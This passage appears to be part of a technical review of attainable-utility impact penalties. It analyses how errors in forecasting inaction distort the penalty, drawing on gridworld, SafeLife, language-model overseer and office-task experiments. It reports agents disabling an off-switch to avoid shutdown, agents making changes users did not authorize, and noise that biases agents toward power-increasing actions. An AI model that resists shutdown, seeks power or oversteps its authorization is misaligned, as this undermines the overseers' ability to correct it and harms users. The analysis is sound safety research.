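The model-free version of AUP failed only Correction. Its comparison with the planners is the only one in the study that changes the source of the counterfactual while keeping most other things the same, because the planners used the attainable utilities that the model-free agent had learned. But the model-free agent would have failed even with perfectly accurate values, because its one-step no-op value allows for disabling the switch a step later. The comparison therefore tests the length of the simulated inaction, not its accuracy, and is not evidence that an agent without a perfect model forecasts inaction badly.

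When the penalty weight $\lambda$ was above 1, the model-free agent did not disable the off-switch, but it also never finished its task in any of the gridworlds. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward, so every attainable utility drops to zero. The scaled penalty for that step is exactly 1, so the agent's total reward for reaching the goal is $1-\lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is above 1.

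Turner and colleagues also varied the settings of the model-free agent. Five random auxiliary functions were enough for good behaviour in Options. The best discount factor there was about 0.996, and performance fell as $\gamma$ approached 1. They attribute the fall to the auxiliary values, which take more experience to learn when distant rewards count for more. If they are right, this is an early sign that badly learned values weaken the penalty, though changing $\gamma$ also changes what the penalty measures.

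Rollout length made little difference to the planners, provided the rollouts covered the relevant events. That result depends on the perfect model, which adds no error when it runs for longer. A learned model can add error at every step.

### SafeLife and the first learned forecast

The gridworlds have dozens of states and a single side effect to avoid. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a test environment in which researchers could not list the possible accidents in advance. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. Under these rules, a small disturbance can spread a long way.

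The agent walks around the grid, adding and removing living cells. It earns points for creating patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green patterns earn it no points and many break easily, so they serve the same purpose as the vase. Some levels also have spawners, which create new cells at random.

To score side effects, the SafeLife software copies the level's initial state and runs it forward for as long as the episode lasted, without the agent's actions. Chance can make a single run unrepresentative, so the software samples the next 1,000 states and calculates how often each position holds each type of cell. It does the same from the end of the agent's episode. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of frequencies, which is roughly the number of cells that would have to move multiplied by how far they would move.

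In a deterministic level, the difference between two runs without interference is exactly zero. In a level with spawners, it is about 10% of the average number of randomly generated cells, and it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of sampled states $n$ grows.

The score therefore depends on the true no-agent future, which the agent never sees. Wainwright and Eckersley withheld it deliberately because they considered a full simulation appropriate for scoring but not for training. They suggested that agents might learn approximate simulations of their own.

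Their own trial penalty needed no forecast because it penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. On levels without spawners, a moderate weight gave a fair trade-off between the task and side effects, although safety remained poor. On levels with spawners, the penalties for random growth outweighed the task reward. In an otherwise empty region, such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them create new patterns, which is a larger version of the sushi problem.

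In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave a SafeLife agent a learned forecast instead. The agent acted at random for the first 100,000 steps, and the images it collected were used to train an encoder, a network that compressed each observation into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned the action values $Q$ for this reward.

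The researchers then froze the value network, so the forecast stayed fixed while the policy changed, and trained the policy for another 3.9 million steps. At each step the agent's penalty was $\lambda\,|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)|$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.001 to 0.1. Its whole forecast of inaction was one number from the network, $Q(s,\varnothing)$, rather than a simulated future. That number estimated future auxiliary reward, which was computed from a reduced image of the screen.

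The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), with no penalty. Most tasks had four random sets of eight levels, with several runs on each set:

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells, no spawners | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells, no spawners | About 75% | About the same |
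| Create patterns, more green cells, no spawners | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

These were good results for a penalty with one almost arbitrary auxiliary goal, but they are hard to interpret as a test of forecasting because three of the four tasks have no spawners. In those tasks the green patterns don't change unless the agent disturbs them, so a copy of the starting state is already a correct prediction of how they would look if the agent did nothing.

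Results from a simple starting-state penalty support this. On the red-cell task and the level with more green cells, agents trained with that penalty caused fewer side effects than those trained with AUP, but also earned less reward. On the spawner task, they usually earned no reward. That task is the only one of the four in which random changes made the starting state a poor baseline, and AUP did well there.

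A low side-effect score also doesn't show that the value network was accurate. Turner and colleagues reported how the auxiliary rewards rose during training, but not how far the network's no-op values were from the true ones. An agent can leave green cells alone for other reasons, such as moving less, and the agent stopped moving entirely at the largest penalty weights. Turner and colleagues also suggest that the penalty may have acted as a shaping reward, an extra signal that happens to make a task easier to learn. The AUP agent collected more reward than an unpenalized agent on two tasks, which fits this explanation.

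### When the auxiliary goal was harder to learn

Of the experiments in this record, a sweep over settings in SafeLife comes closest to varying the quality of the forecast. The encoder compressed each observation to 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. When there was more than one, each auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of them. For most training set sizes, using more numbers was associated with more side effects.

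The training curves suggest a reason. Auxiliary rewards built from more numbers were harder to learn, and Turner and colleagues presume that the value network for such a reward was poor. A poor network would give wrong values for both the action and the no-op, so the difference between them would be a less accurate measure of the agent's impact.

This is suggestive at best, because a different encoder changes what the auxiliary reward depends on as well as how well the network learns it. Some of the extra side effects could come from an auxiliary goal that is less sensitive to damage. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the auxiliary reward fixed and varying only the network's training.

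The sweep had other puzzling results. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. With a one-number encoder, reward fell as levels were added, perhaps because one number can't describe many different levels. Four or eight auxiliary functions gave worse results than one, although in the 2019 gridworlds more functions had meant fewer side effects. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who did not explain it.

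Even the worst AUP setting beat plain PPO on side effects, regardless of the number of levels. Either the penalty works despite a fair amount of error in its values, or part of its benefit depends little on the comparison between acting and not acting. The sweep doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The size of the benefit also varied between sets of levels. On the easiest pattern-creation task, AUP's side effects were 27.8% of PPO's in the main comparison, but just over half of PPO's in the sweep, with the same default settings and newly generated levels. Forecasting error would need to have a fairly large effect to be distinguishable from that much variation.

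### An agent that learns from its own steps

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the agent learned its forecast while learning its task. It acts in six gridworlds, each seven squares by five, where it gains 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. In some of them, a human is trapped in a vat. The agent's smash action breaks every vat next to it, up to four at once.

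The penalty is the average loss in attainable utility relative to a no-op, taken over random reward functions. Gains cost nothing. The agent learns the values with an unusual rule:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow \max\{Q_i(s,a),\; y_i\}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the ordinary Q-learning target, the latest auxiliary reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Estimates can rise under this rule but never fall. In a deterministic environment, estimates that start low rise to the correct value and stay there. If outcomes were random, the rule would preserve the luckiest one the agent had seen for each action, including the no-op. These gridworlds are deterministic, so the experiment doesn't expose this weakness.

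A second term rewards the agent for improving the trapped human's position, again relative to a no-op. The agent has no information about the human's goals, so it uses its own learned values for the human's location. This works because the agent can also get stuck in a vat, and so learns that being stuck there is bad for nearly any goal.

Tong and colleagues ran six seeds and switched the terms on and off. In the simplest world, with nobody trapped, adding the penalty to the task reward raised the share of vats that survived from 3.8% to 99.5%. In another layout, the penalty raised survival only from 49.9% to 66.6%. When a human was trapped in the simplest world, the agent with the penalty alone preserved 99.7% of the vats but rescued the human in only 0.3% of episodes. Adding the second term raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

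The penalty worked as designed in the failed rescues. If the agent does nothing, the human stays in the vat, and a correct forecast of inaction includes that outcome. A better forecast would not have prompted a rescue, because the fault lay in using inaction as the baseline.

### Language models as judges of the alternative

Fewer papers on impact penalties appeared after 2020. When Marklund and colleagues described the research on side effects in November 2026, they cited only examples from 2017 to 2020. Researchers have nevertheless applied AUP to language-model agents.

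Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace its attainable utilities with scores from a panel of overseers:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

Here $q_i(s,a)$ is the score that overseer $i$ gives to action $a$, and $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action. The agent picks the action that maximizes utility minus $\lambda\Delta(s,a)$.

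The experiments used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the player and rated the usefulness of each available action from 0 to 10. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, each scoring actions on one criterion, such as honesty or preventing harm. If two overseers score an action 3 and 5 points below the baseline action and the other three score the two actions equally, the penalty is 8, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the action loses 4 points of utility.

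These games have no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest ethical violations in each situation as the baseline. They counted the violations with separate calls to Sonnet 4.5. No model has to predict a future in which the player stays passive. The overseers compare two actions, and any forecast of the consequences is implicit in their scores.

The weight $\lambda$ is not fixed either. After each step it changes by $0.1\times(\ell_t - \alpha)$, where $\ell_t$ is the number of avoidable violations in that step and $\alpha$ is the rate the designer will accept. With a target of 10%, one violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so it takes nine clean steps to cancel one violation. In the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were as follows:

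| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The zero in the top row is true by definition, because a violation counts only if the baseline action would have avoided it. The other rows show that the method can hold violations near a chosen rate, with no visible loss of reward at the loosest target. In a separate test on software tasks, Overman and Bayati again came close to their target rates, and the results varied little across four choices of baseline action.

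That robustness is encouraging, but it comes largely from the feedback. If the overseers barely distinguish a harmful action from the baseline, the penalty for it is too small, violations occur, and $\lambda$ rises until the penalty is large enough. An inaccurate comparison therefore leads to a higher $\lambda$ and a more timid agent. This works only if someone observes the violations soon after they happen. The agents in the earlier experiments had no such feedback, and impact penalties are meant to help with side effects that nobody thought to look for.

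### Recent tests without an impact penalty

Other recent work measures the side effects of language-model agents without forecasting what would happen if the agent did nothing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agent made a change that the user had not authorized in 15.2% of all 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the models had broadly similar success at the tasks.

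The benchmark's software replays the agent's changes on the initial state and compares them with a list of permitted changes. Only the agent changes anything in this simulated office, so inaction would leave the initial state as it was, and the evaluators don't have to predict its outcome. An inaction baseline could not have replaced the list, though. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but two emails fit that description, and forwarding the wrong one changes the world about as much as forwarding the right one.

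*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) does use counterfactual futures. Its training procedure saves the state of the environment at a decision point, tries several kinds of action from that state, and lets the agent continue normally after each. The outcomes train a controller to predict which kind of action, such as asking the user for clarification, has the highest expected utility. During training, the environment produces the outcome of each alternative, but afterwards the controller has to estimate them from the text of the interaction. The continuations are in effect rollouts under the agent's own policy, but the method uses them to rank actions rather than to penalize departures from a no-op.

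Some safety tools also use learned world models. *DreamGuard* (2026) predicts the next state before a language-model agent acts and estimates the risk from that prediction. It has no baseline for what would happen without the action, so its risk estimate can't separate the agent's effects from changes that would happen anyway, such as the deletion of a file that was going to be deleted whatever the agent did.

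The research closest to the missing experiment is *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026), which trained a model to predict the difference between two futures. The paper ran simulations in synchronized pairs with different actions, so that random events common to both cancelled out before the model learned from the data. In physics-based environments, this model ranked actions better than models that predicted each future in full. This is direct evidence that how an agent learns to compare futures affects the quality of the comparison. However, the paper used the model to choose rewarding actions, and the method needs a simulator that can run the same events twice.

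An agent in the world cannot rerun a situation to see how another choice would have turned out. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what actually happened cannot, by itself, determine what a different action would have led to under the same hidden disturbance. Neither that paper nor the work of Kim and colleagues applies a counterfactual model to an impact penalty.

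## How prediction errors change the size of the penalty

No experiment has measured how a wrong forecast of inaction changes a working penalty, but much of the answer follows from the formula. Take a single auxiliary goal, and let $\Delta = Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)$ be the true difference in attainable utility between acting and doing nothing. The agent has only estimates of these two values. Its figure for the action is off by $e_a$ and its figure for the no-op is off by $e_\varnothing$, so the penalty it calculates is

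$$|\Delta + e_a - e_\varnothing|.$$

Only the difference between the two prediction errors distorts the penalty. An agent that overrates both the action and the no-op by 5 gets the right penalty, but if it overrates only the no-op by 5, it gets a penalty of 5 for an action that changes nothing.

### Which errors cancel

How much error the two estimates share depends on how they are produced. If one value network scores both actions from the same state, a mistake about the state as a whole affects both estimates equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Estimates from two separately simulated futures share less error.

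Kim and colleagues prove a strong form of cancellation for their counterfactual world models. Their method starts with an ordinary world model that turns random noise into a next state. It works backwards from the state that actually occurred to the noise that would have produced it, then reruns the model with that noise and a different action. If the model's only fault is a wrong idea of how often each kind of noise occurs, the counterfactual is exact. Other faults remain. If the model's predictions are off by at most $\varepsilon$ and the recovered noise reproduces the observed state to within $\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}$, the counterfactual is off by at most

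$$(1+\Lambda)\,\varepsilon + \Lambda\,\varepsilon_{\text{inv}},$$

where $\Lambda$ limits how much more strongly the noise can affect one situation than another. With $\Lambda = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{inv}} = 0.05$, the limit is 0.4, so errors that do not cancel can also grow.

A test of the method used the browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti and birds. Jumping doesn't move the obstacles, so they should look the same in the real and imagined transitions. The pixel error for the obstacles was 2.34 with the counterfactual model and 9.57 with an ordinary world model that imagined the transition from scratch. Some of that gap is due to chance, because new obstacles appear at random, but a penalty computed by comparing the real and imagined images would count all of it as impact.

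Close agreement between the two forecasts can also be a bad sign, because a model that ignores the action predicts the same future either way, which makes every penalty zero. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of whether text-based world models respond to a change in the planned actions. Only the paper's own model responded to a statistically significant degree. The comparison models' responses either were unrelated to the true differences or went in the opposite direction.

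### Why noise favours inaction

Suppose an action has no impact at all, so $\Delta = 0$, and the two errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their difference also averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The absolute value throws away the sign, though, and the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|e_a - e_\varnothing| = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma.$$

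Noise in the agent's predictions adds a penalty to every action except the no-op. For the no-op, the agent compares its prediction for doing nothing with itself, so the penalty is exactly zero however wrong that prediction is.

If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the expected penalty for a harmless action falls to $2\sigma\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\pi}$. At $\rho = 0.9$ this is about $0.36\,\sigma$, roughly a third of the penalty when the errors are uncorrelated. Because of the square root, the penalty falls slowly as the correlation rises, and the correlation has to exceed 0.99 to bring it below $0.1\,\sigma$.

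The next table gives the expected penalty for actions with different true effects. The last column is for a measure that counts only losses.

| True change in attainable utility | Absolute value, independent errors | Absolute value, correlation 0.9 | Losses only, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of $3\sigma$ | $3.02\,\sigma$ | $3.00\,\sigma$ | $3.01\,\sigma$ |
| Loss of $\sigma$ | $1.40\,\sigma$ | $1.00\,\sigma$ | $1.20\,\sigma$ |
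| None | $1.13\,\sigma$ | $0.36\,\sigma$ | $0.56\,\sigma$ |
| Gain of $\sigma$ | $1.40\,\sigma$ | $1.00\,\sigma$ | $0.20\,\sigma$ |
| Gain of $3\sigma$ | $3.02\,\sigma$ | $3.00\,\sigma$ | $0.01\,\sigma$ |

Large impacts still receive roughly the right penalty on average, but small ones become hard to distinguish from no impact. With independent errors, a real loss of $\sigma$ raises the average penalty only $0.27\,\sigma$ above that of a harmless action.

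Counting only losses halves the penalty for a harmless action. But an action that really does raise the agent's attainable utility then gets a smaller penalty than one that changes nothing, because noise is less likely to make a gain look like a loss. Among actions that do equally well at the task, noise therefore makes the agent favor the ones that increase its power.

These are averages, and a single comparison can go either way. With independent errors and an absolute-value measure, an action with a true impact of $3\sigma$ receives a smaller penalty than the average for harmless actions about 9% of the time. A planner that searches through many plans for one with a low penalty will tend to find such cases, which is a separate problem from noise in the penalty for a given action.

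Suppose the factory robot from earlier estimates every value with an independent error of size 1. Its two auxiliary goals have attainable utilities of 10 and 6 if it does nothing. A harmless step then has an expected penalty of $2 \times 1.13 = 2.26$. Dividing by 16 and multiplying by $\lambda = 0.67$, the setting in the 2019 gridworlds, gives a penalty of about 0.095 per step. If the robot needs ten harmless steps to earn a reward of 1, the penalties caused by noise offset nearly all of that reward. With slightly larger errors, it would stand still. A designer who sees this will probably lower $\lambda$, which also lowers the penalty for smashing machines.

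The distortion depends on the size of the error relative to the attainable utilities, and a high discount factor makes it worse. With $\gamma = 0.996$, delaying every future reward by one step lowers a value by only 0.4%, so the true differences between ordinary moves are mostly small fractions of the values. An unshared error of 1% hides these differences, but it doesn't hide a shutdown, which removes nearly the whole value.

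The stepwise baseline exempts doing nothing from the penalty. Under the inaction baseline, even an agent that has never acted is penalized for errors in the forecast it has carried forward from the start.

### Why more auxiliary goals do not help

Prediction errors don't cancel when AUP adds up the changes for many auxiliary goals, because the formula takes the absolute value of each change before adding. Every goal contributes a positive amount, so the average over goals approaches $1.13\,\sigma$ instead of zero.

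Averaging over more goals reduces the scatter around that figure but doesn't correct the error in the figure itself. The measured penalty of a harmless action has a standard deviation of about $0.85\,\sigma$ for one goal and $0.16\,\sigma$ for the average over 30 goals with independent errors.

Averaging over 30 goals before taking the absolute value would reduce the expected penalty to about $0.21\,\sigma$, but the penalty would then track only the agent's average power. The reduction also depends on errors being independent between goals, which is unlikely when the agent scores all the goals from one predicted state. If the agent wrongly expects a door to stay open, it overrates every goal behind the door. Averaging several independent estimates for the same goal, before comparing the action with the no-op, reduces the noise without changing what the penalty measures.

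### Two layers of baseline error

For a penalty on power, a forecast of inaction can fail in two places. The agent has to predict the state that doing nothing leads to, and then estimate what it could achieve from there. Let $\tilde s$ be the true idle state, $\hat s$ the predicted one, $V$ the true attainable utility and $\hat V$ the agent's estimate. Then

$$\hat V(\hat s) - V(\tilde s) = \underbrace{\big[V(\hat s) - V(\tilde s)\big]}_{\text{wrong state}} + \underbrace{\big[\hat V(\hat s) - V(\hat s)\big]}_{\text{wrong estimate of power}}.$$

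Suppose a robot stands in a corridor whose door is about to close. Its attainable utility is 10 with the door open and 2 with it closed. If the robot predicts that the door will stay open, the first term is 8. If it also values the open corridor at 7 instead of 10, the second term is −3, and the total error is 5. If the robot instead correctly predicts that the door will close but values the closed corridor at 5, the total error is 3, all from the second term.

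The gridworld planners had perfect models, so they could make only the second kind of mistake. The SafeLife agent got its value for the no-op directly from a network, so nobody could tell from that value which layer had failed.

Errors in some layers also cancel better than errors in others. If the action and the no-op lead to similar states, the agent probably misjudges its power in both by a similar amount, so those errors mostly cancel. But if the action takes the robot out of the corridor, a mistake about the door affects only the no-op branch and doesn't cancel.

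An agent can predict the effects of its own actions well and still be bad at predicting what happens without them, so a poor world model doesn't necessarily limit how much the agent can do. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes a large test on transitions from text games. Language models did particularly badly on changes that the environment makes by itself, which are the changes that a forecast of inaction consists of.

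Ordinary accuracy scores are also a poor guide to the first term, because a model can predict thousands of details correctly and still be wrong about the one that matters, such as a door. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety risks, distinguishes prediction accuracy from usefulness for decisions and notes that a planner can rank the wrong action above the right one even when the usual metrics look acceptable.

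*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduced a world model called LeWorldModel on a navigation task and compared three trained versions of it. Their one-step errors, measured relative to a forecast that nothing moves, differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better for nearby goals, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions for distant goals. The experiment covered one task with 50 episodes per condition and did not involve computing a penalty, so it shows only that low one-step error doesn't guarantee good planning over longer stretches.

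### How errors grow along a rollout

In an inaction rollout, the model predicts each state from the one it predicted before, so an early mistake carries into later predictions. The simulation lemma, a standard result, limits how much error this can cause in a value estimate when the model's transitions and rewards are slightly wrong.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, sharpened it by tracking the overlap between the true and predicted distributions over states. Suppose the model puts up to 2% of the probability on the wrong next states at each step. At least 98% of whatever overlap existed before then survives each step, so after nine steps, the length of the rollouts in the 2019 gridworlds, the overlap is at least

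$$0.98^9 \approx 0.83.$$

The model has misplaced at most about 17% of the probability. Adding 2% nine times gives nearly the same result, 18%. After 100 steps, however, addition gives an impossible 200%, while the overlap method gives 87%.

In the gridworld off-switch test, attainable utilities under the goal of staying on run from 0 to 250. Misplacing 17% of the probability can shift the expected value at the end of a rollout by at most about 42. If both branches were off by that much in opposite directions, the difference between them would be wrong by 83. The true difference between disabling the switch and being shut down is about 250, so it would still be detectable despite this error, but a small side effect could easily be hidden.

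This calculation assumes that the agent scores the end of the rollout with values it learned from real experience. If it plans onward inside the faulty model instead, the errors keep accumulating. For rewards between 0 and 1, and a model that gets the rewards right, the original lemma and Lobel and Parr's version limit the error in a value to

$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

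where $\delta$ is the share of probability misplaced per step. (Lobel and Parr write it as $\epsilon_T/2$.) With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.996$, the first limit is 1,245, which is no limit at all when no value can exceed 250. The second is 208. Both hold for every policy, so they also hold for the optimal values that AUP compares.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the second limit, which shows that the limit can't be improved. The agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but its model predicts that it will move to a worthless state with probability $\delta$ at each step. An idle agent that wrongly expects a 2% chance per step of being switched off is an example, and it estimates the value of idling as 42 instead of 250.

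When states are positions or speeds, the error is a distance, and it depends on whether the world pulls nearby states together or drives them apart. If each step can stretch a gap between two states by a factor $L$, and the model adds a new error of up to $\varepsilon$ every time, the total after $H$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}).$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the sum as $\varepsilon L^H/(L-1)$ for $L$ above 1. Over nine steps, the sum is about 75 times the one-step error if $L = 1.5$, 9 times if $L = 1$, and less than twice if $L = 0.5$.

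Prediction errors that shrink over longer horizons matter for inaction baselines, because many things settle down when left alone. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a test of world models in simple physical scenes, the prediction error on one task fell as the horizon grew, probably because a spinning object came to rest. On other tasks, the error of one model grew exponentially despite being low in the short term, while three other models deteriorated much less. A robot can more easily predict what will happen if it idles in an empty room at night than if it idles in a busy kitchen.

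Long rollouts do better in theory than their reputation suggests. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that error growing in proportion to the horizon is generally the best achievable, and that many model-free methods do worse. It attributes poor results in practice to one-step errors that are not small in the sense the theory requires.

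Measurements on language models fit that reading. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the next state in several text environments. Its predictions were exactly right 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 79% of the time in WebShop, a simulated online store. They then had agents act inside the model and replayed those actions in the real environment. The replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents working directly in the household, and 67% as often in the store. If every wrong prediction had ruined the run, nine steps at 79% accuracy would have left a success rate of only 12%, so most of the mistakes evidently didn't affect the task. Such mistakes can still distort an impact penalty, which is meant to cover things that don't matter for the task.

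One way to slow the growth of prediction errors is to predict further ahead in a single jump. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared a model that needed up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead with one that made the prediction in a single step. The step-by-step model was more accurate up to about one second but less accurate beyond a second and a half. Inaction rollouts suit single-jump prediction unusually well because the actions are always the same, so a model would only have to learn what follows a given number of no-ops.

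Wang and colleagues keep the intermediate steps but don't feed predicted states back into the model. Their model lists the change that each action makes, and ordinary software applies the changes in order. At ten steps, their method beat the strongest comparison model that worked from the raw history by 12.3% in a science environment and 9.3% in a business simulation. When they planted a false fact in the starting state, it persisted through a step-by-step rollout, but its effect faded with their method.

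*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that long rollouts become considerably more reliable when 100 models are trained instead of the usual handful and their internal signals are normalized. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) surveys many such remedies, including returning regularly to observed evidence instead of relying on one long simulation. It concludes that none of them removes the problem.

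The stepwise baseline already includes this remedy, but the inaction baseline can't use it. With a 2% prediction error per step, the guaranteed overlap between the predicted and true idle worlds after a thousand steps is less than one part in a hundred million, so the two could be completely different.

In both designs, the same faulty model predicts both branches. After a harmless action, the branches stay close together, so the model tends to make the same mistakes in both, and these cancel when the branches are compared. This matters most when the true difference is small, as it is here. After a drastic action, the branches separate and the errors no longer match, but by then the true difference is usually large. Chance events complicate this, because two simulated futures can differ by luck even when the model is perfect.

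### Errors in the divisor

An error in the forecast of inaction enters AUP's scaled penalty twice, because the no-op values also make up its divisor, or normalizer, $\text{Scale}(s)$. If an action raises or lowers the attainable utility of every goal, the scaled penalty reduces to

$$\left|\frac{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)} - 1\right|.$$

When the factory robot seizes a second machine, its total attainable utility rises from 16 to 22, so the correct scaled penalty is $22/16 - 1$, or about 0.38. If the robot underrates both no-op values by 10%, the penalty becomes 0.53, and if it overrates them by 10%, the penalty becomes 0.25. Underrating the no-op values increases the apparent gain and reduces the divisor, which both raise the penalty. Overrating them does the reverse. When an action lowers every utility, the ratio of the new total to the no-op total is below 1 and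 the same percentage error changes the penalty less, so errors in the no-op values distort the penalty for gaining power more than the penalty for losing it.

Division also changes which shared errors cancel. If the robot overestimates every value by 10%, the scaled penalty stays the same. If it overestimates every value by 2 points, the difference stays at 6 but the divisor grows from 16 to 20, so the scaled penalty falls to 0.30.

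Prediction errors are most dangerous when the normalizer is small. In the off-switch example, an agent one step from shutdown has a no-op value of 1 and a value of 250 for disabling the switch, so the scaled penalty is 249. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that it has a 2% chance of surviving if it does nothing. This error of two percentage points raises the no-op value to about 6 and cuts the scaled penalty by a factor of six, to about 41, which would still deter almost any agent.

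Turner and colleagues give a general limit in a proof. If the penalty and the normalizer are each within $\varepsilon$ of their correct values, the error in the agent's reward is at most

$$\frac{\lambda B}{C}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{C-\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is the smallest correct normalizer in any state and $B$ is the largest sum of normalizer and penalty. With $\lambda = 0.67$, $B = 32$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 0.09 if $C$ is 16 and 10.7 if $C$ is 2. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $C$, there is no limit.

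The original 2018 version of AUP uses a different normalizer, called ImpactUnit. It is the agent's own estimate of the penalty for a tiny reference action, such as using a little energy to make one paperclip. The designer sets a budget of $N$ units, and the agent never takes an action whose penalty exceeds the whole budget.

Tiny actions are the hardest to measure. Suppose an action's true impact is $0.01\,\sigma$. One noisy estimate will average about $1.13\,\sigma$, which makes the unit, and therefore the budget, over a hundred times larger than intended. The 2018 definition guards against an oversized unit by having the agent keep the smallest non-zero estimate it has ever made, and it suggests also taking the smallest over 50 similar actions. This makes the unit too small. The smallest of 50 independent noisy estimates averages about $0.035\,\sigma$. Noise alone adds roughly thirty times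 that to the penalty for an ordinary harmless action, so an agent with a budget of a few units could hardly do anything. The minimum can only fall as estimates accumulate, so the agent would become more cautious the longer it ran. Even so, a unit that is too small is safer than one that is too large.

### What the convergence proof guarantees

Turner and colleagues prove that the learned penalty converges by bounding its error. Each of the $n$ auxiliary goals contributes two errors, one for the action and one for the no-op, so if every learned value is within $\varepsilon/2n$ of its limit, the total penalty is within $\varepsilon$ of its own limit. With 30 goals and every learned value off by 1, the total can be off by 60. They then show that the combined reward converges, and that the agent's values for that reward do too.

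The conditions are demanding:

- The numbers of states, actions and auxiliary goals are finite, and $\gamma$ is below 1.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, while gradually shifting to the actions it thinks best.
- The learning rates shrink over time, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The sum of their squares has to be finite.
- The normalizer is positive everywhere and itself converges.

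The second condition is awkward for a safety method because the agent has to keep smashing vases to learn the right penalty for smashing one, and each vase must be replaced. This is fine in a simulator that resets after every episode. The last condition fails in any state where the agent can achieve nothing under any auxiliary goal, because the normalizer is zero there.

Their own experiments did not meet the third condition because the learning rate stayed at 1, so every new observation completely replaced the old estimate. This is efficient in a deterministic gridworld, but where outcomes vary, the no-op value would jump to match the latest outcome and never settle.

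The proof also gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't bound the error in the penalty after 6,000 episodes, and it doesn't cover neural networks or learned world models. It guarantees that the penalty converges to the correct one-step penalty, but in the off-switch test that penalty lets the agent disable the switch.

### Nayebi's bounds under learning error

Nayebi comes closer to a guarantee for an agent with imperfect estimates. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, which reward, in order of decreasing weight ($\alpha_1 > \dots > \alpha_5$), waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. The low-impact term is the AUP penalty computed from the agent's beliefs. It averages the change in several auxiliary utilities between the agent's beliefs before and after the action, and needs no normalizer because every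 utility lies between 0 and 1.

A failure means that the agent acts without approval or shuts itself off, lies, or has any impact penalty at all. For a single round, Nayebi proves that

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error in the learned total utility, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. The margins $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ measure how much the safety terms outweigh the terms below them. With weights of 14, 10, 6, 4 and 1, a task reward between −1 and 1, and an impact penalty of either 0 or 1, the margins are 10, 6 and 2. If planning is perfect, the chance of failure is at most about 3% for a model error of 0.01 and about 15% for an error of 0.05.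 For errors above 0.33, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the chance of failure.

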